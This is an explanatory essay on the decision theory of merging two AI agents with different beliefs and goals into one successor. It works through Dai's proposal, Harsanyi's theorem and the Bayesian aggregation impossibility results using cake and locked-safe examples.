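# Merging AI agents that hold different beliefs into one successor

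## What does it mean for two AI agents to merge?

Two AI agents merge when they build a single new agent, hand their resources over to it and stop acting separately. This successor acts on a compromise between their goals. People who think about advanced AI are interested in mergers because they might let systems with different goals cooperate without policing each other forever. Most of the relevant mathematics is older and comes from economics, where theorists studied how to combine several people's preferences into one consistent group ranking.

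The AI version of this proposal goes back to *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a short message that Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, sent to the SL4 mailing list on 16 July 2008. It describes two AIs that create a third and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The third AI tries to optimise a weighted average of the first two AIs' utility functions (numerical scales of how much an agent values each outcome).

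Dai started by considering companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things that the other does not. A merged company avoids some of these problems but has higher agency costs for as long as it exists. Agency costs are the losses and monitoring that result when managers act for owners whose interests they don't fully share.

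The balance might be different for two AIs. A successor that actually optimises the agreed utility function has no interests of its own to monitor, so the original AIs need to check it only once, while they are building it. Dai thought this check would be much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. His argument depends on that premise more than on any other, but he offered it only as an impression. Whether real systems could carry out such a check is a separate question from whether they would want to merge.

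If the premise holds, Dai suggested, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one agent to get the most out of cooperation. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves could achieve nearly the same result by adopting a common utility function and having a trusted third party verify and enforce the change. However, he noticed that once only two such groups remain, nobody is left to serve as the third party.

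Dai ended the message by clarifying, for "nit-picking decision theorists", that the successor would maximise expected utility under a linear combination of the two AIs' priors as well as a linear combination of their utility functions. The priors are needed because an agent cannot choose its actions without beliefs about what they will bring about. Nearly all the difficulty in the subject comes from combining the priors.

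### The terms, with a cake

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes two people, Alice and Bob, who jointly own a robot that is about to find a cake. Alice and Bob can stand for the two original agents, and the robot for their successor. The robot can give the whole cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or cut it in half. Alice and Bob each value no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30.

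The numbers 0, 20 and 30 make up Alice's *utility function*, and Bob's looks the same for his own share. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains how an agent's choices between gambles determine such a scale. A bad outcome and a good one serve as the endpoints. The position of an outcome in between is the chance of the good one, with the bad one otherwise, that would leave the agent indifferent between the gamble and that outcome. Alice's 20 means that she is indifferent between half the cake for certain and a two-in-three chance of the whole cake, with nothing otherwise. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so Alice could write 0, 200 and 300 instead and make exactly the same choices.

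A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent starts from, before it sees the evidence. The robot's camera may show the cake with a red tint or a green one, and Alice's prior might give red a probability of 90 per cent. *Expected utility* is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The whole cake has a utility of 30 for Alice, so a promise of the whole cake if the tint is red and nothing if it is green has an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. A *Bayesian agent* maximises expected utility under one prior and one utility function, and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. If Alice is a Bayesian agent, she will choose that promise (27) over half a cake for certain (20).

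The *Pareto condition* requires the successor to prefer one option to another whenever every original agent does, judging by its own beliefs and values. If Alice and Bob would both rather split the cake than let it rot, the robot must rank splitting above rotting. An agent's *fallback* is what it expects, judging the same way, if the agents don't merge. If Alice thinks a scramble for the cake would be worth 12 to her, she will turn down any robot from which she expects less than 12.

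Under one further assumption, the Pareto condition completely determines the form of the successor's utility function, even though the condition seems very weak. A successor that violated it would sometimes choose an option when both of its makers wanted a different one, and it is hard to see why they would build such a successor.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The result is due to the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was concerned with society and its members, but the argument applies to any group of agents and any further party that ranks options on their behalf. Suppose that each agent ranks lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, by expected utility, and that the successor does so as well. Suppose also that whenever all the agents are indifferent between two lotteries, the successor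 is indifferent too. Then the successor's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + a constant.

The exact wording of the Pareto condition determines which signs the weights a₁ and a₂ can have. Pivato sets out the variants in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, following the economist John Weymark. The indifference version alone allows negative weights, and so allows a successor that works against Alice. Adding the requirement that the successor rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every agent does rules out negative weights. If the successor must also rank a lottery strictly higher whenever no agent thinks it worse and at least one thinks it better, then every weight is positive.

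The weights are unique, apart from a common scaling factor, as long as each agent cares about some choice that leaves the others indifferent. The cake provides such choices. For example, Bob is indifferent between splitting the cake evenly and a gamble that gives him the whole cake with probability 2/3 and otherwise gives it to Alice, since both are worth 20 to him. Alice prefers the even split, which is worth 20 to her, while the gamble is worth 10. The size of a weight means little by itself, because it depends on the scale of the agent's utilities. If Alice rewrites her utilities as 0, 200 and 300, her weight has to shrink to a tenth of its previous value to keep the successor's behavior the same.

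Why should the successor add utilities together, and not multiply them or look only at the worse-off agent? Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that needs hardly any mathematics. Let Alice receive either an apple, which she likes, or a coconut, which she likes least of all fruit. Let Bob receive either a strawberry or a coconut, with the same attitude to coconuts. Now compare two ways of using a fair coin:

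- Heads, Alice gets the apple and Bob the strawberry; tails, both get coconuts.
- Heads, Alice gets the apple and Bob a coconut; tails, Alice gets a coconut and Bob the strawberry.

Alice has an even chance of an apple in either gamble, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent between the gambles, so the successor must be too. The successor also goes by expected utility, so if we set its utility for two coconuts at zero, half its utility for "apple and strawberry" must equal half its utility for "apple and coconut" plus half its utility for "coconut and strawberry". The halves cancel, so the value of pleasing both agents is the value of pleasing Alice alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone. When Bob's fruit stays fixed, the successor must also follow Alice's ranking of gambles, so her contribution to its utility is her own utility times a constant. The same is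 true for Bob, and the two constants are the weights.

The proof assumes that everybody agrees on the coin's odds. Suppose instead that Alice thinks heads is 90 per cent likely and Bob thinks it is 10 per cent likely. Alice is still indifferent between the two arrangements, because she gets her apple on heads in both. Bob now prefers the second, because he thinks it gives him a 90 per cent chance of a strawberry and the first only 10 per cent. Since they are no longer both indifferent, the proof no longer shows that the successor must add their utilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that Harsanyi's framework presupposes agreement on the probabilities of every lottery, so individuals can differ in what they want but not in what they believe. They call this rather restrictive, and observe that much real disagreement is about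 beliefs. Everyone wants peace and prosperity, for example, but people have very different views about how to get there.

A different objection to the theorem, the best known among philosophers, is that utility numbers built from choices between gambles may not measure well-being, in which case a sum of them need not support utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report this as John Broome's "standard objection". It matters a good deal for ethics but very little for a merger, because nobody needs to claim that the successor does what is morally best. The two agents want their preferences to count, and the numbers do represent those preferences.

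A more practical worry is that a real successor would satisfy the Pareto condition only roughly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that the theorem tolerates this. If the successor sometimes ranks one option below another that every agent thinks is no better, but never by more than ε on its own utility scale, then its utility function stays within ε/2 of an exact weighted sum at every option. For example, if the gap never exceeds 2 points, the successor's utility for any option is within 1 point of what an exact Harsanyi successor would assign.

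### The shape of the possible deals

Another way to derive the weighted sum is geometric, and it shows more plainly what the two agents are choosing between. A policy specifies what the successor will do given each thing it might observe. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. Giving Alice the whole cake is the point (30, 0), splitting it is (20, 20), and giving Bob the whole cake is (0, 30).

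Critch assumes that the successor can draw a random number before it acts and use it to choose which of two policies to follow from then on. A mixture of two policies gives each agent the corresponding mixture of expected utilities, so every point on the straight line between two attainable points is also attainable. The attainable region is therefore convex. For example, if half a cake were worth only 12 to each agent, the point (12, 12) would lie below the line from (30, 0) to (0, 30), and both agents would do better with a coin flip for the whole cake, which is worth 15 to each in expectation.

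A policy is *Pareto optimal* if nobody can improve it for one agent, in that agent's own judgement, without making it worse for the other. These policies lie on the upper right edge of the region. Because the region has no dents, a straight line can touch it at any point on that edge without cutting into it. The slope of the line gives the ratio of two weights, and the weighted sum of the two expected utilities is highest at the point where the line touches. So every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights.

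The reverse is guaranteed only when both weights are above zero. If Alice's weight is zero, the successor has no reason to help her even when doing so would not hurt Bob, so a policy that maximises the sum may be wasteful.

So far the argument has concerned a weighted sum of two expectations, one for each agent. If the agents share a prior, both expectations use the same probabilities, and one can move the weights inside:

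w × E[Alice's utility] + (1 − w) × E[Bob's utility] = E[w × Alice's utility + (1 − w) × Bob's utility].

The right-hand side is the expected value of a single utility function under a single prior, which is what a Bayesian agent maximises. Critch derives Harsanyi's formula as the special case of his own result in which the players have the same beliefs. The successor can then be an ordinary Bayesian agent with the shared prior, and its weights stay fixed no matter how many observations it makes.

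### One case with a shared prior

Suppose Alice and Bob both think the tint is 90 per cent likely to be red. They consider the three simple divisions and a fourth option, in which Alice gets the whole cake if the tint is red and Bob gets it if the tint is green. The table shows what each of them expects from each option, and the weighted sum for two choices of Alice's weight.

| What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects | Sum if Alice's weight is 1/2 | Sum if Alice's weight is 3/4 |
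|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Red to Alice, green to Bob | 27 | 3 | 15 | 21 |

With equal weights, the robot cuts the cake in half. With three quarters of the weight on Alice, it gives her everything. At a weight of two thirds, it is indifferent between giving her the whole cake and splitting it (30 × 2/3 = 20). By symmetry, it gives Bob the whole cake once Alice's weight falls below one third. Anywhere between one third and two thirds, they share. If each had a fallback of 12, the amount they could expect from a scramble, Alice would refuse a robot that gave her a weight of a quarter, since she would get nothing, and Bob would refuse one that gave her three quarters.

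When Alice and Bob both put red at 90 per cent, letting the tint decide who gets the cake is a lottery with odds they agree on. Its weighted sum is an average of the sums for giving the whole cake to Alice and giving it to Bob, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. Whatever the weights, the robot therefore does at least as well by giving the whole cake to one of them, and Alice and Bob gain nothing by making the division depend on what the camera shows.

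### Disagreement that survives an exchange of evidence

Agents often assign different probabilities because one has seen something the other has not. Merging under Dai's scheme resolves this without an extra step, because both agents give all their information to the successor.

Suppose Alice and Bob both start at even odds on whether the camera has a red filter or a green one. Alice has a test photograph that is nine times more likely if the filter is red, and Bob has an independent one that is nine times more likely if it is green. Alice is then at 90 per cent for red and Bob at 10 per cent, but they differ only because they have seen different evidence, since their priors were the same. Once they show each other the photographs, the evidence cancels out and both return to 50 per cent, where the successor can start.

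Now suppose that neither has a photograph, so they have no evidence to share, and Alice starts at nine to one for red while Bob starts at nine to one for green. If a photograph arrives that is nine times as likely under a red filter as under a green one, Bayes' rule multiplies both their odds on red by nine. Alice moves to 81 to one, about 99 per cent, and Bob moves to even odds. As long as they agree on how likely each photograph is under each filter, Alice's odds on red will remain 81 times Bob's however many more they see. Enough photographs would bring both of them close to certainty about the same filter, but that doesn't help a successor that has to act before then.

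Only this second kind of disagreement causes problems for a merger. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), then those probabilities must be equal, even if they are based on different information. Critch therefore assumes that his players have reached common knowledge of each other's beliefs and that neither wants to update further. He considers this assumption critical because people's beliefs should be expected to change as they watch each other bargain, and he leaves the question of how the players reach such a stable state to future work. He adds that a weaker assumption would be enough, namely that the players have a persistent disagreement that the machine cannot mediate.

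When the two agents share a prior, the successor keeps it, and the agents bargain only over the weights on their utilities. When their priors differ, Harsanyi's theorem offers no guidance. Dai first proposed combining the priors linearly, just like the utilities. Less than two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) described a case involving a locked safe in which two AIs would refuse a successor with averaged priors. That leaves open what a successor should believe if its makers have shared all their evidence and still disagree.

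## Why would an agent refuse a successor with averaged beliefs?

Two Bayesian agents might both refuse a successor that averages their beliefs, even if they have nothing against merging as such. Averaging is the obvious compromise when evidence cannot settle a disagreement in time. If Alice thinks something is 80 per cent likely and Bob thinks it is 40 per cent likely, their successor could start at 60 per cent, which is what Dai's linear combination of the priors gives with equal weights.

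In Dai's example, two AIs come across an alien artefact that looks like a safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they can try to open it the next day for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils (units of utility) and the best other use of $1 at 2 utils. Each is 90 per cent sure of its guess at the combination, but their guesses differ because they have different priors. They must decide whether to merge before the day of the attempt.

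We can call these AIs Alice and Bob too. If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils from trying its guess. That is more than the 2 utils it could get by spending the dollar elsewhere, so both pay the dollar and try.

Now suppose they merge into a Bayesian successor that averages their priors. Alice gives her combination a probability of 90 per cent and Bob gives it zero, so the successor gives it 45 per cent. It gives Bob's combination 45 per cent for the same reason. Trying either one has an expected value of 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 utils, which is less than 2, so the successor leaves the safe alone. Alice and Bob can predict this before they merge, and Dai concludes that they would refuse.

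The figure of 45 per cent holds only if each AI gives the other's combination no chance, but relaxing this condition doesn't change the conclusion. Each AI could give the other's combination at most the 10 per cent left over from its own. The successor would then give each combination 50 per cent and expect 1.5 utils from trying either one, which is still too little.

The successor is 90 per cent sure that one of the two combinations will open the safe, which is as confident as Alice and Bob each were. It walks away because it would have to spend two dollars for that 90 per cent chance, while Alice thought she could get it for one.

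### Whose dollars count?

Alice's refusal does not quite follow yet. She should compare the 2.7 utils she expects without a merger with what she expects from a successor that keeps both dollars, but Dai never calculates the second number. That number depends on whether Alice cares about Bob's dollar, and Dai's description fits either answer.

On one reading, each AI counts only its own dollar and its own winnings. The successor then holds one dollar for Alice and one for Bob, and the contents of the safe go to the AI whose combination opens it. On the other reading, both AIs count all dollars and winnings equally, as they might if they were working for the same cause. The table shows what each AI expects on each reading, given its own prior. It assumes that the successor must commit to all its guesses before it sees whether any of them works.

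| Combinations the successor tries | Each counts only its own: Alice, Bob | Both count everything: Alice, Bob | Total the averaged successor expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 4 |
| Alice's only | 2.7, 2 | 4.7, 2 | 3.35 |
| Bob's only | 2, 2.7 | 2, 4.7 | 3.35 |
| Both | 2.7, 2.7 | 2.7, 2.7 | 2.7 |

If the successor weights the two utility functions equally, it tries neither combination on either reading, so the last column stays the same. Only Alice and Bob's feelings about that choice change from one reading to the other.

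If each AI counts only its own dollar and winnings, both expect 2.7 from a successor that tries both combinations and 2 from one that tries neither. The averaged successor prefers to try neither, so it violates the Pareto condition. Both AIs also expect less from it than their fallback of 2.7, so both refuse it, as Dai thought. They both want both attempts, but for contradictory reasons, which economists call spurious unanimity. Alice is certain that Bob will waste his dollar, but she doesn't mind because it isn't hers.

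If both count everything, it does bother Alice when both of them try, because she thinks Bob wastes a dollar that could have produced 2 utils for the cause they share. She still expects only 2.7 utils, but now she would expect 4 if neither tried. Bob thinks the same about Alice. Both welcome the averaged successor because it does what they prefer to their fallback.

Without a merger, Alice and Bob would not leave the safe alone, because they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each expects to gain by trying their own combination, whatever the other does, but both expect to end up worse off if they both try than if neither does. Alice expects trying her combination to turn a dollar worth 2 utils into 2.7 utils, whether or not Bob tries his. Bob reasons likewise, so they would spend both dollars. Alice would prefer a successor that tries only her combination to one that leaves the safe alone, since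 she expects 4.7 utils from it, but Bob expects only 2 and would never agree. If the successor tossed a coin to decide whose combination to try, each would expect 3.35 utils, which is also worse than leaving the safe alone.

So the same two priors, averaged in the same way, produce a successor that both AIs refuse on one reading and welcome on the other. Dai introduced the safe to show the effect of different priors rather than different utility functions, but the AIs refuse only if both differ. Each AI assigns 3 to the contents and 2 to the dollar, so it is easy to miss that their utilities differ in who gets the contents and whose dollar it is.

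The difference in priors is also necessary. A guess is worth a dollar only if it has at least a two-thirds chance of being right, since 3 × 2/3 = 2. If Alice and Bob had the same prior, they could not both be that confident in rival combinations. They would agree that at least one of the guesses was not worth a dollar, and neither would mind if the successor declined to make it.

The problem can arise even if the AIs aren't completely selfish. Suppose Alice values a dollar spent on Bob's goals at a fraction s of a dollar spent on her own, and Bob does the same for her. She then expects 2 + 2s from a successor that tries neither combination. If both of them try, she still expects 2.7, because she gives Bob no chance of winning anything. She therefore refuses the averaged successor as long as s is below 0.35, so two AIs that each cared a third as much about the other's goals as about their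 own would still stay separate.

### Changing the weights

From here on, assume that each AI counts only its own dollar and winnings, since this is the reading on which Dai's conclusion holds. An equal average may be the wrong compromise. Alice and Bob could give the successor a different *compromise prior* (a single prior formed from their two) by changing the *credence weight* (the share that each AI's prior receives).

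| Credence weight on Alice's prior | Chance the successor gives Alice's combination | Chance it gives Bob's | What it tries | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 45% | Neither | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 63% | 27% | Neither | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 72% | 18% | Alice's | 2.7 | 2 |
| 1 | 90% | 0% | Alice's | 2.7 | 2 |

No credence weight gives both Alice and Bob the 2.7 they each expect from staying separate. If Alice's credence weight is at least about 0.74, the successor tries her combination, because 0.74 × 90 per cent is about two thirds. Bob then refuses to merge, since he expects only 2 from the successor. If her weight is below about 0.26, the successor tries Bob's combination and Alice refuses. For any weight in between, it tries neither and they both refuse.

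No formula for combining the priors into one would solve this problem, because no single prior would make the successor pay for both attempts. The successor would have to give each combination at least a two-thirds chance of being correct, but the safe has only one correct combination, so the two chances cannot add up to more than 100 per cent.

Changing the weights on the utility functions doesn't help either, because Alice's weight applies equally to the 2 utils she gives up by trying her combination and the 3 utils she might win. If the successor thinks her guess is a bad use of her dollar, giving her utility more weight won't change that.

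The AIs could also toss a coin and let the successor copy the winner's prior while still serving both of their goals. Alice would then have an even chance of a successor that tries her combination, worth 2.7 to her, and an even chance of one that tries only Bob's, worth 2 to her. Her expected value is 2.35, so she refuses this as well, and so does Bob.

There is one exception. If the successor can see the result of the first attempt before deciding on a second, it may be willing to make the second. With equally averaged priors, if Alice's combination failed, it would raise its probability for Bob's from 45 per cent to 0.45/0.55, or about 82 per cent, and try that one. But it expects to lose 0.65 utils (2 − 1.35) on the first attempt, and the chance of a good second attempt is worth only 0.25 utils beforehand, so it still leaves the safe alone.

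With a credence weight of 0.75 on Alice's prior, however, the plan works. The successor gives her combination a probability of 67.5 per cent, just enough to justify trying it. If it fails, the probability of Bob's combination rises from 22.5 per cent to about 69 per cent, which is also just enough. Bob is certain that Alice's combination will fail and that the successor will then try his, so he expects 2.7. Alice also expects 2.7, and neither has a reason to refuse. Any weight between about 0.72 and 0.78 on either agent's prior has this effect.

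The AIs could find this narrow loophole only by choosing the weight to suit this particular safe. Still, because of it, the argument against every possible prior works only if the successor has to decide on both attempts in advance. Dai doesn't state this assumption, but it fits his setup, which gives the AIs until the next day to decide whether to try their guesses.

### An "irrational" successor

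Alice and Bob might try to rescue the averaged successor by adding a clause to the merger agreement, requiring it to try both combinations tomorrow and use the averaged prior for everything else. Both would accept this, but the successor, judging by its own prior, would expect a total of 2.7 utils from obeying the clause and 4 from ignoring it. Alice and Bob would therefore have to build it so that it could not back out. They would also need a separate clause for every disagreement of this kind, including those they had not thought of when they merged.

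Alice and Bob could both accept a successor that tried both combinations without being told to. Such a successor would have to evaluate Alice's guess with Alice's prior and Bob's guess with Bob's, acting as though each of two incompatible combinations had a 90 per cent chance of being correct. No Bayesian agent with the stakes in the example could do that, because no single set of probabilities makes both attempts worthwhile in advance.

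Dai concludes that two rational AIs may be unwilling to merge into a rational AI but willing to merge into an "irrational" one. He uses "rational" in the sense of standard decision theory, and the scare quotes around "irrational" are his. He therefore thinks that we shouldn't expect Bayesian rationality to constrain AIs, and that we need a broader definition of rationality. In another example from the same post, about paperclips and staples, conflicting goals lead to a similar refusal.

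He thinks the problem arises because decision theorists developed the standard theory to describe and guide individuals, whereas an AI may have to represent the beliefs and interests of a group. The AI might be the product of a merger, or somebody might have designed it from the start to benefit many people. If he is right, the problem can arise without a merger, since a designer who builds one system for two people with different priors faces the same choice as Alice and Bob.

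The example shows that AIs with a choice in the matter can have good reason to reject a Bayesian successor, so we can't assume that merging Bayesian agents will produce another Bayesian agent. Differing priors alone don't force them to refuse, since Alice and Bob welcome the averaged successor once they care equally about all the dollars. One example with convenient numbers also can't establish how common refusals would be. We would need a general proof to tell whether the problem comes from these particular stakes or from giving the successor a single prior and a single utility function.

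## Why can no single prior and utility function satisfy both agents?

The problem with the safe also arises with other numbers. If two Bayesian agents have different priors and different goals, any Bayesian successor that isn't a copy of one of them will go against some preference they share. Economists have known versions of this result since 1979. The short proof compares two calculations of the successor's value for the same option.

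A *state* is one way the world might turn out to be, and an *act* assigns an outcome to each state. The cake example has two states, a red tint and a green one. Suppose for now that nobody can cut the cake, so the robot can only give it to Alice, give it to Bob or let it rot. One act is "Alice gets the cake if the tint is red, and otherwise it rots." Alice and Bob each value getting the cake at 30 and the other two outcomes at 0. Alice thinks the tint is 90 per cent likely to be red, Bob thinks it is 10 per cent likely, and they have no evidence left to exchange.

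An act can also award a lottery instead of a definite outcome, for example by having the robot roll a die. Alice and Bob agree on the odds of each roll even though they disagree about the tint. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced this framework in 1963, and the economist Philippe Mongin uses it to set out the proof in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*.

### The proof

Harsanyi's theorem stopped working when Alice and Bob disagreed about the odds of a coin. It works again if we apply it to acts instead of outcomes. Their disagreement about the tint is then part of how each of them values an act, and the only coins the theorem needs are ones that choose between acts at odds both accept. So if the successor satisfies the Pareto condition and ranks lotteries by expected utility, its value for every act must be a weighted sum:

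value = w₁ × (Alice's expected utility) + w₂ × (Bob's expected utility).

The sum may also include a constant, but it is 0 if both agents and the successor value the rotten cake at 0. Each expected utility uses that agent's own prior, so there is no problem yet.

A Bayesian successor must arrive at the same value using a single probability for red, p, and two utilities, a if Alice gets the cake and b if Bob gets it. In the table, the cake rots whenever the condition fails.

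| Act | Alice expects | Bob expects | Weighted sum | Bayesian value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the cake if red | 27 | 0 | 27w₁ | p × a |
| Alice gets the cake if green | 3 | 0 | 3w₁ | (1 − p) × a |
| Bob gets the cake if red | 0 | 3 | 3w₂ | p × b |
| Bob gets the cake if green | 0 | 27 | 27w₂ | (1 − p) × b |

The last two columns have to match in every row. Adding the two rows about Alice's cake gives a = 30w₁, and substituting this into the top row gives p = 0.9, unless w₁ is zero. The two rows about Bob's cake likewise give p = 0.1, unless w₂ is zero. The successor cannot put red at both 90 and 10 per cent, so one of the weights must be zero. If Bob's weight is zero, the successor puts red at 90 per cent and cares only about whether Alice gets the cake. It is then a copy of Alice, and Bob has no reason to help build it because he could expect 12 from a scramble.

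When only Alice's cake is at stake, Bob doesn't care what happens, so a successor that gives Alice any weight has to bet on the tint at Alice's odds. Likewise, it has to bet at Bob's odds when only Bob's cake is at stake. A Bayesian agent can't do both, because it uses the same odds for every bet, no matter who stands to gain.

The same steps work for any number of states and outcomes. Write p₁ and u₁ for Alice's prior and utility function, p₂ and u₂ for Bob's, and p and u for the successor's. Choose any outcome as a baseline and set everyone's utility for it to zero. Now take an act that produces outcome x in state s and the baseline in every other state. The two ways of calculating its value must agree, so

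p(s)u(x) = w₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + w₂p₂(s)u₂(x).

Next take the act that produces x in every state. Each agent's probabilities sum to 1, so they drop out:

u(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x).

Multiplying this by p(s) and subtracting the equation before it gives

w₁u₁(x)[p(s) − p₁(s)] + w₂u₂(x)[p(s) − p₂(s)] = 0.

This equation must hold for every state, outcome and lottery. Unless the two utility functions represent the same preferences or exactly opposite ones, there are two lotteries between which Bob is indifferent but Alice is not. Subtracting the equation for one lottery from the equation for the other cancels Bob's terms and leaves w₁[p(s) − p₁(s)] = 0 in every state, so either Alice's weight is zero or the successor has her prior. Swapping the roles shows the same for Bob. Both weights can therefore be positive only if Alice and Bob have the same prior.

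### When one prior is enough

If the priors agree, the last long equation holds for any choice of weights, and the successor combines the utilities as in Harsanyi's theorem.

If the utility functions agree, the equation for a single state reduces to p(s) = w₁p₁(s) + w₂p₂(s), with weights that sum to 1. The successor keeps the shared utility function and takes a weighted average of the priors, so Dai's linear combination is exactly right. This explains why the two readings of the safe example give different results. When both AIs count every dollar and every prize, they have the same utility function, so the averaged successor's expected utility for each choice is the average of theirs. When each AI counts only its own dollars and prizes, their expected utilities from trying both combinations add up to 5.4, but the averaged successor expects a total of only 2.7.

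Exactly opposed goals are a stranger exception. Suppose the cake cannot rot either, so one of them must get all of it and anything that helps Alice hurts Bob. With a weight of 0.95 on Alice and 0.05 on Bob, a successor that assigns red a probability of about 94.4 per cent satisfies the Pareto condition. It is more confident about red than Alice is, because their opposed goals push its belief away from Bob's. But it is not much of a compromise, since it always wants Alice to have the cake.

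### The published theorems

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) examines general procedures for combining the beliefs and values of a group's members. It assumes that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and the group's values only on the members' values. It also requires that the group adopt any belief all its members share and that the group's decisions be Pareto optimal. The paper proves that only dictatorial procedures for combining beliefs meet these conditions, meaning that the group always adopts the beliefs of one particular member.

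Allowing the AIs to adjust the successor's prior to suit their goals would not help. Hylland and Zeckhauser's conditions rule out such adjustments, including the one loophole in the case of the safe, which required the AIs to choose a credence weight to suit the stakes. But the proof above makes no assumption about how the successor got its prior. Even if Alice and Bob chose p after studying each other's utility functions in detail, the table would still require p to be both 0.9 and 0.1.

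Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish studied two agents with given beliefs and utilities in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989). According to Mongin, they used a framework in the style of Anscombe and Aumann and obtained the two-person version of his own theorems. Mongin's version for two agents assumes that the priors differ and that the utility functions are neither the same scale nor exact opposites. Its conclusion depends on the wording of the Pareto condition.

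| What the successor must respect | Bayesian successors that do |
|---|---|
| Shared indifference between two acts | A copy of one agent, or an agent with the same prior as one of them and exactly the opposite goals |
| Shared judgements that one act is at least as good as another | A copy of one agent |
| Shared strict preferences | A copy of one agent |
| Strict preferences of one agent when the other has no objection | None |

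Even a copy of Alice fails the condition in the bottom row. Alice doesn't care whether Bob gets the cake or it rots, so her copy doesn't care either. But the condition requires the successor to prefer giving Bob the cake, because he would like it and Alice has no objection. This condition is hard to give up, since a successor that violates it might waste things that one of its makers values.

The proof also relies on lotteries with odds that both agents accept, but two agents who disagree about everything else might disagree about dice too. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, avoids this assumption by using the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives every probability from an agent's own choices and takes no odds as given. Savage does assume that events can be divided as finely as one likes. If two agents have priors of this kind, they always agree that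 some event is exactly 50 per cent likely, however much they disagree about others. For instance, Alice and Bob might agree that the camera's clock is equally likely to show an odd or an even number of milliseconds. The proof can use such an event in place of a coin toss.

In this framework too, Mongin found that only dictatorial rules satisfy the weaker Pareto conditions and that no rule satisfies the strong one. For groups of three or more, the proof needs technical assumptions to ensure that the agents differ enough. Without these assumptions, a compromise may exist by coincidence. Suppose Carol wants Alice to have the cake exactly as much as Alice does, but puts red at 50 per cent, while Alice stays at 90 per cent and Bob moves to 70 per cent. If Alice and Carol have equal weights, their combined expectations are the same as if they both put red at 70 per cent. Bob also puts red at 70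 per cent, so a Bayesian successor with that prior can give all three of them positive weight. If Bob moved to 71 per cent, the weights on Alice and Carol would have to change to match him.

### Small disagreements and short menus

The theorem applies even when the agents nearly agree. If Alice gives red a probability of 51 per cent and Bob gives it 49 per cent, the same algebra requires p to be both 0.51 and 0.49, and the successor must still copy one of the two agents.

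The practical loss from such a small disagreement is much lower, though. Suppose a successor gives red a probability of 50 per cent and weights the two utility functions equally. It values a policy that gives the whole cake to Alice if the tint is red and to Bob if it is green at 15, the same as tossing a fair coin for the cake. If Alice and Bob give red 51 and 49 per cent, each expects 15.3 from the policy, so each expects to lose 0.3 if the successor tosses the coin instead. If they give red 90 and 10 per cent, each expects 27 from the policy and the loss is 12. The loss is proportional to the gap between their priors, but it also grows with the stakes. Two agents who nearly agree could accept an averaged successor as a good approximation, as long as it never makes very large decisions that depend on the remaining difference.

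Agents might also be unsure of their own priors. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) describe a result by Danan and colleagues (2016) about agents who consider a range of priors plausible. Such an agent ranks one act at least as high as another only if the first act's expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the range. A successor of the same kind can give every agent positive weight if at least one prior falls within all of their ranges. For example, if Alice accepts any probability of red from 40 to 95 per cent and Bob accepts any from 5 to 60 per cent, the successor can give both of them positive weight because their ranges overlap from 40 to 60 per cent.

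However, this result treats every prior in an agent's range as equally plausible. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows some priors to be more plausible than others. He proves that the successor must then ignore at least one agent unless all the agents consider the same prior most plausible. If Alice's single best guess is 51 per cent and Bob's is 49 per cent, the successor must ignore one of them, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible as their own.

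The theorem depends on the successor having many options. The proof compares acts in which only one agent has anything at stake, and the successor may never face such acts. Suppose the cake can again be cut but cannot rot, and the robot has just five policies. It can give the whole cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, split it evenly, give it to Alice if the tint is red and Bob if it is green, or do the reverse. If Alice thinks red is 90 per cent likely and Bob thinks it is 10 per cent likely, they agree only on how to rank the last three policies. Both expect a utility of 27 from giving the cake to Alice on red and Bob on green, 20 from the even split and 3 from the reverse.

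A Bayesian successor that assigns red a probability of 90 per cent and weights Alice's utility at 0.8 and Bob's at 0.2 values these three policies at 22.2, 20 and 7.8. It ranks them in the same order as Alice and Bob do, so it satisfies the Pareto condition for them without being a copy of either agent. But it would give Alice the whole cake, because it values that at 24.

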